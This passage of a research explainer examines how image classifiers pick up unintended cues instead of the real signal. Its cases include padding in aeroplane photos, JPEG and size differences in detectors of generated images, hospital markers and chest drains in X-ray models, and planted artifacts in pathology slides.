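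Describing an image as a combination of fine and coarse wave patterns can separate features that overlap in it. Schnake and colleagues cite earlier work by Kauffmann and others that used this approach and found that some anomaly detectors responded to whether software had smoothed the jagged edges in an image, a response that would be difficult to see on an ordinary heatmap.

The choice of dictionary determines which cues a user can find. Schnake and colleagues say that users can discover new concepts with a dictionary learned from the images, but not with one specified by experts. The learned elements have no names, however, so someone still has to interpret them.

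Researchers tested a learned dictionary on handwritten digits after adding a watermark to every training image of a 6. To find the dictionary elements responsible, they used a mask that marked the watermark's exact position. The experiment therefore measured how well the method could isolate and remove a known cue. It did not measure how often the method would detect an unknown one.

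## How can resizing, padding or compression create a cue?

Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a small group of aeroplane photographs whose relevance maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The researchers' software had added these edges because the deep network accepts only square images.

The software first scaled each photograph so that its longer side measured 256 pixels. It then padded the photograph to a square by repeating its edge pixels and passed the central 227 by 227 pixels to the network.

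The software shrinks a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels to 256 by 192, then adds 32 rows of padding at the top and 32 at the bottom to make it square. The central crop removes 14 or 15 rows from each end, which leaves 35 rows of padding, or 15% of the network's input. The corner crops used in training also have 35 padded rows, but with 32 at one end and 3 at the other.

### Why sky makes the padding smooth

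The padding above a photograph repeats the photograph's top row of pixels, so each column of the padding is a single colour. If that row crosses a tree, neighbouring pixels might have brightness values of 200, 40 and 180, and the padding becomes strong vertical stripes. If the row crosses clear sky, the values might be 200, 201 and 200, and the padding becomes a smooth blue band.

Photographs of aeroplanes in flight often have sky along both the top and bottom edges, because pointing the camera upwards leaves out roofs and trees. Most other subjects in the benchmark, apart from birds in flight, stand or float on something, so the bottom edge shows ground, floor or water. A smooth blue band along both edges is therefore good evidence for an aeroplane. The Fisher vector classifier also used the sky, but it received the photographs without padding.

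### Six ways to make a photograph square

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the network used the padding by making the photographs square in six ways and comparing the network's average score for "aeroplane" for each. The table gives the results for photographs of aeroplanes.

| Method | What the network receives at the edges | Average aeroplane score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | Repeated edge pixels | Baseline |
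| Sky blue | One colour, taken from a test photograph | Fell less than with cropping |
| Mirroring | A reflection of the nearby image | Fell |
| Cropping | The photograph itself, with its ends cut off | Fell more than with sky blue |
| Random colour | One random colour per image | Fell far more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Random pixel values | Fell most |

The noise result is weak evidence by itself, because the network had never received photographs with noisy edges and its score might have dropped for any sufficiently strange input. Comparing sky-blue padding with randomly coloured padding is more informative, because both add flat bands that differ only in colour. In two aeroplane photographs that the researchers show in detail, sky-blue padding raised the score slightly, although its colour did not match the actual sky.

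In the same test on photographs without aeroplanes, mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score, while padding with a suitable flat colour raised it. This is the strongest result of the set because it shows that smooth padding counts as evidence for an aeroplane even when the picture contains none.

The researchers then divided these photographs by shape. About 3,800 were in landscape format and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were in portrait format and needed it at the sides. Flat padding raised the aeroplane score less in the portrait photographs. The researchers relate this to the upward tilt of the camera, which keeps objects on the ground out of the bottom edge of the picture. Another possible reason is that aeroplanes are wide, so few of the training photographs of them may have been in portrait format. The network would then have had little opportunity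 to learn about padding at the sides.

The network depended only partly on the padding. When noise replaced the smooth bands, the positive relevance at the edges disappeared, but the relevance in the middle of the image barely changed. The researchers' earlier measurements had also shown that the network relied only weakly on the surroundings of aeroplanes. The tests measured average scores, so they do not show how many aeroplanes the network would have missed without the padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues were more concerned about false detections, and warned that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many of them.

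### Real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs

A relevance map could reveal the padding because it occupies its own part of the image. Compression alters the whole image, so its effect is much harder to see on a map. Researchers studying detectors of AI-generated images have found compression cues by inspecting files and saving the same images in different ways.

These detectors classify images as real or generated, and compression affects them more than it affects most classifiers. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that a good classifier will still recognise a cow after compression. But generated images can look just like photographs, so a detector has to rely on faint traces that the generator leaves in the pixels. Compression and resizing also leave faint traces there.

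JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. If the number is 10, a strength of 37 is stored as 4, and opening the file multiplies it back to 40. If the number is 3, the same strength is stored as 12 and restored as 36. Larger numbers produce smaller files but larger errors. PNG preserves every pixel exactly.

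*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six datasets for training detectors of generated images. All six stored the generated images as PNGs. The real photographs were JPEGs in five of the datasets, and in the sixth most were JPEGs that had been resaved as PNGs, which does not remove the traces of compression.

They used one of the six, GenImage, which combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. They trained one detector for each generator, and each was almost perfect on new images from its own generator. When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors classified more of them as real. The BigGAN detector classified every generated image as real at JPEG quality 95, which is very light compression.

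This result could mean that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEGs, or that compression had erased the generator's traces. Grommelt and colleagues therefore repeated the test on real photographs of faces stored as PNGs. A real photograph has no generator's traces to erase, so compression should not make it look more real to a detector that relies on them. The table shows the percentage of these photographs correctly classified as real by the detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

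| PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45 | 94.84 | 98.93 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 100.0 |

Compression changed the detector's output from "generated" to "real" for almost a fifth of the photographs. The detector must also have used other features, since it classified most of the uncompressed photographs correctly.

The researchers then trained new detectors on real photographs of quality 96 and generated images that they had compressed to the same quality. For testing, they compressed every generator's images at quality 95 and ran every detector on them. The original detectors averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the new ones averaged 67.2%.

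The new detectors were also slightly better at detecting images from generators not used in their training. This surprised the researchers, because the difference in format was the same for all eight generators and should have helped a detector trained on one generator to detect images from the others. They suggest that some generators learn to imitate JPEG traces from their own training photographs. A detector might then learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation, which would help less with other generators.

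### How resizing turns a difference in size into a difference in pixels

Image generators usually produce images of a fixed size, while photographs vary in size. The detectors in the GenImage experiments receive only 224 by 224 pixels, so they can't detect an image's original size directly. But a photograph of 450 by 450 pixels shrinks by about half to fit, while a generated image of 256 by 256 shrinks by only an eighth, and the amount of shrinking affects the traces left in the image.

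To test whether detectors used these traces, Grommelt and colleagues grouped real photographs by size. They used detectors trained on images of matched JPEG quality, because the original detectors classified nearly all the real photographs correctly from their compression. Detectors tended to make more mistakes on photographs about as large as the generated images in their training data. The BigGAN detector, trained on generated images of 128 by 128 pixels, did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on generated images of 1,024 by 1,024, did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector, trained on generated images about as large as most of the photographs, showed no clear trend. Some size groups contained very few photographs, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single group.

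They also trained detectors on images matched in both size and JPEG quality. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 percentage points worse at detecting images from another generator, Wukong. Both generators produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, so some of the detectors' earlier success had probably come from the shared size.

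A step meant to protect a detector from such differences can also put them into the pixels. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, studied a detector by Corvi and others. To make the detector insensitive to resizing, its developers had cropped a random 8% to 100% of each training image and resized the crop to 256 by 256 pixels. However, all the generated images already measured 256 by 256, while many of the photographs were larger.

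For example, a square covering half of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph is about 392 pixels wide and has to be shrunk, while a square covering half of a generated image is 181 pixels wide and has to be enlarged. No square from a generated image was large enough to need shrinking, so traces of shrinking appeared only in real photographs.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested the detector on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, all 512 by 512 pixels, which they resized to between a quarter and twice their original side length. The detector's score for "generated" dropped sharply when they shrank the generated images even a little. Enlarging the photographs made the detector more likely to classify them as generated. Their own detector, trained on real and generated images of equal size, was much steadier, though it also failed on severely shrunken generated images.

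### Reversing the cue on purpose

An experiment in *BIAS-ID* provides the clearest evidence that how images are stored can, by itself, determine what a detector learns. Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, varying only the compression. For the first detector, they compressed both classes at random qualities. For the second, they compressed only the real photographs, at quality 80, and for the third only the generated images.

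They then compressed the test images at various qualities and recorded the score shift, which is the detector's score after compression minus its score before. A score of 0 means "real" and 1 means "generated". To summarise a detector, they add the average shifts for real and generated images at each quality level *l*, ignore the sign of the sum, and average over all the levels *L*:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \left| \overline{\Delta}_l(\text{real}) + \overline{\Delta}_l(\text{generated}) \right|$$

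Suppose compression makes a detector less certain, so that its scores for real photographs rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and its scores for generated images fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 sum to 0, and Ricker and colleagues call this a lack of robustness. If the scores for both classes move in the same direction, the shifts do not cancel out, and Ricker and colleagues call the detector biased.

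| Compressed in training | Shift for real | Shift for generated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, random quality | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

Compression pushed the scores towards whichever class had been compressed in training. The detector trained with compressed real photographs also did badly on uncompressed ones. Their average score fell by 0.489 when they were compressed, so it must have been at least 0.489 beforehand, which is near or above the middle of the scale.

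The combined measure can wrongly suggest that a detector has learned to use compression as a cue. A detector might look for a generator's traces and label an image "real" when it finds none. If compression erased those traces, generated images would shift towards "real" but photographs would not, so the shifts would not cancel out. The shift for real photographs is therefore better evidence of a compression cue, for the same reason as in the test on faces.

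Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors and found that none was completely unbiased. JPEG compression moved the scores of two of them, AIDE and SPAI, strongly towards "real". Increasing compression in WebP, a newer image format common on websites, moved another detector's scores towards "generated". Three detectors gave enlarged images higher scores for "generated", as the detector by Corvi and others had.

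The cause is less certain for these published detectors than in the planted experiment, because nobody retrained them with different compression. All six also reacted to rotation. The researchers suggest this may be because developers seldom rotate images in training. In that case, the detectors would be reacting to unfamiliar input rather than a learned cue.

### Differences in storage can also distort a test

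Compression raised AIDE's accuracy on one pair of datasets, even though it pushed the scores towards one class. Someone who looked only at accuracy could mistake this for robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a similarly misleading result for detectors that do not learn from labelled images. On GenImage, one such detector seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression. Correcting for the difference in format changed this trend but not which generators were easy or hard to detect.

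Part of the odd result remained after the correction. Heavy compression still made BigGAN's images easier to detect, raising the chance that the method ranked a generated image above a real one from 87.9% to 97.9%. The study attributes this rise to the way compression interacts with BigGAN's images, which were small and had been enlarged.

Using the same file format for both classes is not enough to rule out a compression cue. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEGs of the same size. After a reviewer's question, they examined the first 250 files of each class. All 250 real faces had the same quantisation table, whose numbers added up to 1,483, and all 250 generated faces had another, whose numbers added up to 375. A program could sort these files into real and generated by reading only the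 tables in their headers.

The best detector ranked a generated face above a real one 99.6% of the time. On 80 screenshots the figure was 45.6%, and the margin of error included chance performance. Singh and colleagues first attributed this to a failure to cope with new kinds of image. They now think the loss of a compression cue explains it equally well, because taking a screenshot processes real and generated images alike. The real faces had been compressed more heavily than the generated ones, so a detector that associated compression with "real" would have done well on them. However, the researchers have not yet resaved all the faces with the same compression table and repeated the test, and the screenshots differ from the faces in many other ways.

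### Creating a difference or exposing one

Whether processing creates a cue or exposes an existing difference depends on whether both classes go through the same processing. Software that treats every image alike cannot add information about the label. If two classes had exactly the same mix of contents, sizes and earlier compression, they would still be equally mixed after resizing. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

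$$I(T(X);\, Y) \le I(X;\, Y)$$

Here *X* is the original image, *Y* is its label and *T*(*X*) is the processed image. *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another. The inequality holds as long as the processing does not depend on the label.

By this standard, padding exposed a difference that was already in the photographs, because the same software padded all of them and only the sky distinguished the aeroplanes. Resizing likewise exposed a difference in size between photographs and generated images. But exposing a difference can determine whether a classifier uses it. Padding widened a single row of sky pixels into a band of 17 or 18 rows at each end of the image. The detector never received the original image sizes, but resizing left traces of them in the pixels it did receive.

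Compressing only one class can create a cue where none existed, as the planted experiment shows. Two identical copies of a photograph would become distinguishable if one were saved as a JPEG and the other as a PNG. It is harder to say whether compression created the cue in GenImage, because its real photographs were already JPEGs when its makers took them from ImageNet. The difference was already in the data they collected, but storage created it if the starting point is the photographed scene.

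The inequality also does not guarantee that identical processing will remove a cue. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) calls the pairing of real JPEGs with generated PNGs a "trivial format shortcut" and avoids it by saving every image as a JPEG with identical quantisation tables. The headers then no longer distinguish real images from generated ones, but a photograph that was already a JPEG has been compressed twice and a generated PNG only once. Grommelt and colleagues note that the second compression leaves its own traces.

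Saving every image as a PNG also preserves traces of earlier JPEG compression. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) relied on the Synthbuster test set to rule out JPEG cues, because Synthbuster stores both classes without compression. Ricker and colleagues later left out Synthbuster's images from Adobe's Firefly generator because they turned out to be JPEGs saved as PNGs.

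Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried to match the real and generated training images more closely by making each generated image from a real photograph. They passed the photograph through the part of the generator that encodes and rebuilds images, which preserved its size and content. But some of the photographs had traces of WebP compression, which the rebuilt versions apparently lacked. The detector learned to associate WebP with real photographs, and its score for "generated" fell sharply when they applied WebP compression to 500 generated images. A detector they trained on abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs, which had never been compressed this way, was much less sensitive to WebP.

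## What did classifiers of medical images rely on instead of disease?

Detectors of generated images learned traces of compression because the real and generated images came from different sources. Medical datasets often have the same weakness because developers combine archives from several hospitals to get enough training images. These hospitals differ in their scanners, image processing and how ill their patients are.

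Most studies of medical classifiers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

### How recognising the hospital can rank patients

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, compared with only 2% at the second.

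| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 300 | 700 |
| Second hospital | 20 | 980 |

A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score. Its AUC comes from comparing the scores of a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia and a randomly chosen patient without it. The first hospital accounts for 300 of the 320 patients with pneumonia (93.75%) and 700 of the 1,680 without it (41.7%).

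In 54.7% of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia comes from the first hospital and the other from the second, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In 42.7%, both come from the same hospital and have equal scores, which counts as half right. The classifier ranks the remaining 2.6% incorrectly. Its AUC is therefore 54.7% plus half of 42.7%, or about 76%, although it has no information about the patients' lungs. At either hospital alone, its AUC is 50%.

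A classifier can also combine information about the hospital with some ability to detect disease. If it still ranks the first hospital's patients above the second's, but has an AUC of 75% within each hospital, its AUC on the pooled X-rays is 54.7 + 0.75 × 42.7, or 87%. The developer could report this 87% even though the AUC would be 75% at either hospital that used the classifier.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

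Something similar happened with real X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

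The researchers suggest two reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The researchers' labelling software also counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC, in percent, on new patients.

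| Training X-rays | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

Training the network on both collections barely changed its score at either hospital, yet it scored 93.1% when the researchers pooled the two hospitals' test X-rays. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, scored 86.1% on the same pooled set.

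Pooling the test X-rays also raised the test scores of networks trained at a single hospital, which could not have learned that one hospital had more pneumonia than the other. These networks may have rated Mount Sinai's patients as more likely to have pneumonia because those patients were sicker in general. So part of the 93.1% probably reflects the test set, regardless of what the network learned.

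The difference affects how many false alarms the network raises in use. The researchers set the threshold for each test set so that the network detected 95% of the pneumonia cases. With these thresholds, the network trained on both collections raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled set, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at NIH and in Indiana.

The network trained on pooled data scored 81.5% in Indiana, higher than the other two networks, so pooling did not obviously harm it there. But the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for that score ran from 74.5% to 88.5%.

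### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

To test whether the difference in rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both pooled (%) | AUC in Indiana (%) |
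|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |

This experiment changed the dataset instead of an image. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on the pooled test set. Its score in Indiana fell, although it should have risen if the network had become better at recognising pneumonia. Each fall is uncertain because Indiana had so few cases, but the changes were all in the same direction.

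All these networks started from ImageNet weights. Pretraining may have helped the earlier horse network ignore the copyright tag, but it did not stop these networks from relying on which hospital an image came from.

### Signs of the hospital all over the X-ray

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. They then divided the image into a grid of 49 cells and mapped how strongly each cell indicated the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

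The corners of the image contributed most strongly. In individual X-rays, the maps highlighted laterality markers, the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to show the left or right side. The style and position of these markers differed between hospitals.

These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the ones that detect pneumonia, so they show only that the tokens are a plausible cue for pneumonia. The evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue comes from the experiment with altered rates. Erasing the tokens would probably not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also indicate the hospital.

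Training a classifier at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without an error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could use the department as a cue for the disease. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

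### COVID-19 cases from one source and healthy lungs from another

Both hospitals in the invented example had patients with and without pneumonia. If all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, a classifier could score 100% by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that developers had trained many early COVID-19 classifiers on such datasets.

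They assembled a similar dataset to study the effect. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from figures in scientific publications. The negative X-rays were the 112,120 from NIH. For comparison, they made a second dataset from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays taken in the same region of Spain. They expected it to contain fewer unintended cues.

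DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an average AUC above 99% on new X-rays from the same dataset, but averages of 76% and 70% on X-rays from the other. Since guessing gives 50%, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Training on the Spanish dataset did not prevent this drop. Its positive X-rays came from several hospitals and its negative ones from a single hospital, at different times. The beam had passed through the patient from front to back, instead of from back to front, in 58% of the positive X-rays but under 5% of the negative ones.

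The loss in performance remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a difference in how visible the disease was could have explained the loss. Figures in publications tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include infected patients with normal-looking lungs. Simpler classifiers did not do better on the other dataset either.

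### Swapping the markers on two X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues made relevance maps with an extension of integrated gradients that compares each image with many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows printed on published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these other features to diagnose COVID-19.

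The researchers then edited X-rays to test some of these regions. They report the results as log odds, which relate to the network's probability *p* of COVID-19 as follows:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In one test, the laterality markers were swapped between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another, the shoulders in a negative X-ray were moved to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. The probabilities below are calculated from the published log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%.

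| Edited X-ray | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the negative X-ray's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative, with the positive X-ray's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative, with the shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

The marker raised the classifier's estimate of the probability that one patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to nearly 50%, although nothing in the lungs had changed. As a control, the researchers made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The published significance level implies that only four of these raised the score by more than the marker did, which is good evidence that the marker itself affected the score.

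The other two edits changed the log odds substantially but not the diagnosis. The positive X-ray remained clearly positive without its own marker, so the network must have had other evidence. Because these results are for individual images, they cannot show how many diagnoses depend on the markers.

The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the markers and the borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. Their classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the generator must have changed features the classifiers used. This test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lungs.

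Covering the lungs in the X-ray is a more direct test. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026), a study of similar problems in clinical speech recordings, cites work by Haynes and others in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. Those classifiers evidently did not need the part of the X-ray that shows the disease.

### Collapsed lungs recognised by their treatment

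A cue can also come from treatment patients have already received. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the trapped air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays and may be easier to detect than the collapse.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, without using a relevance map, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

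About 80% of the collapsed lungs had already been treated with a drain. The network's AUC was 94% for those with a drain, 77% for those without, and 87% overall. (If the researchers had compared both groups with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be about 91%, so the comparison groups probably differed.) The network was therefore worse at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

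Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not erase the drains and measure the change, so the evidence that the classifier used drains as a cue is less complete than the evidence for the copyright tag. They say that collapsed lungs with drains also had more accurate labels, which could explain part of the gap in performance. A classifier can also score low on one group simply because its cases are hard. In the same study, a network found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which can be explained without an unintended cue.

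Clustering the collapsed-lung cases by the network's internal features, without using any information about drains, provided some further evidence. In the group with many errors, 17% had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The network's features therefore separated cases with drains from those without fairly well, although its training labels did not mention drains. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

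### Rulers and ink on skin, and planted cues in tissue slides

Photographs of skin lesions can contain marks that, like a chest drain in an X-ray, predict the diagnosis without being part of the disease. A doctor may hold a ruler beside a suspicious mole or draw around it in ink before removing it. If doctors do this more often with cancers, the ruler and the ink predict cancer. Coloured patches on the skin could predict a harmless mole if the clinic that uses them photographs mostly harmless ones. The effect of ink on a classifier is unusually easy to isolate, because a dermatologist can photograph the same lesion before and after marking it, without editing the image.

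Merging data from different sources is also a risk. DeGrave and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier whose developers combined sources in a way that linked the source to the diagnosis.

For tissue slides, researchers created the cues themselves to test whether relevance maps would show them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) used slides of skin, breast and lung cancer from a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. A pathologist marked regions on slides from 38 to 72 patients per cancer, and the researchers cut these regions into small square patches. They trained a separate network for each cancer to tell tumour from healthy tissue.

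On new patients, the networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 87% to 95%. The LRP maps highlighted cell nuclei and other parts of cells, and broadly agreed with cancer cells that a pathologist had marked one by one. The researchers then studied three kinds of bias:

- **A bias in the whole dataset.** The labelling method affects every patch. For example, if each patch takes its label from the cell at its centre, a network can learn to ignore cells near the edge.
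- **A bias linked to one class.** The researchers added an artificial flaw to the images of one class, which made it a cue like the copyright tag.
- **A sampling bias.** The researchers left dead tissue out of the training images. The network then has no experience of it and may mistake it for a tumour.

Only the artificial flaw linked to one class is an unintended cue in the usual sense, because it predicts the label in the training data. The missing tissue can't predict the label because it isn't in the training data, and its absence does harm only when the classifier is given a slide that contains it. According to Hägele and colleagues, a map of a single image can reveal the labelling bias or the artificial flaw, but detecting the sampling bias requires a few images that contain the missing tissue.

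The researchers knew what to look for in these experiments, so the results do not show how often a pathologist would notice an unexpected cue. They also used an LRP rule in the convolutional layers that can produce nearly the same map for different classes, as Sixt and colleagues had found.

### Who was in the images and how software processed them

In several of these cases, neither dataset composition nor data representation explains the cue alone.

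| Cue | Part due to composition | Part due to representation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai | Scanners and image processing differed |
| Inverted colours | Inpatients had more pneumonia than emergency patients | The archive stored one department's X-rays inverted |
| Borders of COVID-19 X-rays | Positive and negative images came from different sources | People had cropped images for publication |
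| Chest drain | Many X-rays showed patients after treatment | None |

Converting all X-rays to the same colour scheme would remove the inversion, but the scanners would still differ. Balancing the pneumonia rates would make both the inversion and the scanner differences useless as cues, because neither would then predict the label. No image conversion would stop a classifier from relying on the chest drain, so the developer would need more X-rays of untreated patients.

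Software can also leave cues that are hard to notice. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with classifiers designed to respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property is a potential cue. Sharpness and contrast were both potential cues in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive X-rays. Their Spanish dataset still contained misleading cues. This does not contradict the result, because they took the negative X-rays from elsewhere and because sharpness and contrast are only two of the possible cues.

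In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise each institution in a study to collect both positive and negative cases. This prevents the source of an image from completely determining its label. This advice would not have been enough for the pneumonia networks, because NIH and Mount Sinai each supplied both positive and negative X-rays, in different proportions.

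### What a test at an outside hospital can miss

Testing at another hospital exposed the problem with the COVID-19 networks, and researchers found similar drops in accuracy with other types of scan. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a CT scan classifier whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It also advises suspicion when a classifier is implausibly accurate on its own data and its positive and negative images come from separate sources.

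However, a drop in score at an outside hospital is not enough to identify the cause, because that hospital may have milder cases or apply the labels differently. Zech and colleagues point out that an outside score can even be higher, for instance if the outside dataset contains only clear, carefully labeled examples.

A classifier can also score consistently across hospitals without recognizing the disease. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that detects drains might do well at many hospitals. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. Testing treated and untreated patients separately would expose the problem, but testing at more hospitals might not.

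DeGrave and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The difference in shoulder position between positive and negative patients appeared in both of their datasets. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals where they had not trained. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the outside hospital, it can raise the network's score at the outside hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from these shared cues.

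### Medical classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The main X-ray results date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers have since moved to much larger models, but they still treat unintended cues as a problem. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* noted that these cues are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. To address this, it presented tools for checking X-ray collections before training a classifier on them.

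*Beyond Metadata* (2026) attributes failures in groups of patients to cues such as hospital-specific marks and traces of earlier care, such as the drains. It adds that the information developers have about each image may not identify the groups that matter. For example, a record may contain a patient's age and sex but not whether a drain is visible.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that large pathology models encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' methods of preparing tissue slides, and that this severely reduces diagnostic accuracy. The models picked up these cues even though their training collections were vast and varied. The evidence does not show how many of the classifiers that hospitals now use have the same fault.

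Bender and colleagues also warn that relevance maps can fail to show that a network relies on an image's overall colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. A map might therefore not show that a network relies on a laboratory's stain, or that the network failed to detect a collapsed lung because the patient had no drain.

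## Do classifiers of sound and text show the same problem?

A recording of a patient's speech also contains sound from the room and traces of the microphone, much as an X-ray contains traces of the hospital's equipment. If researchers record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a classifier can tell the groups apart without using the speech. Several teams have tested for this by removing the speech.

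### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

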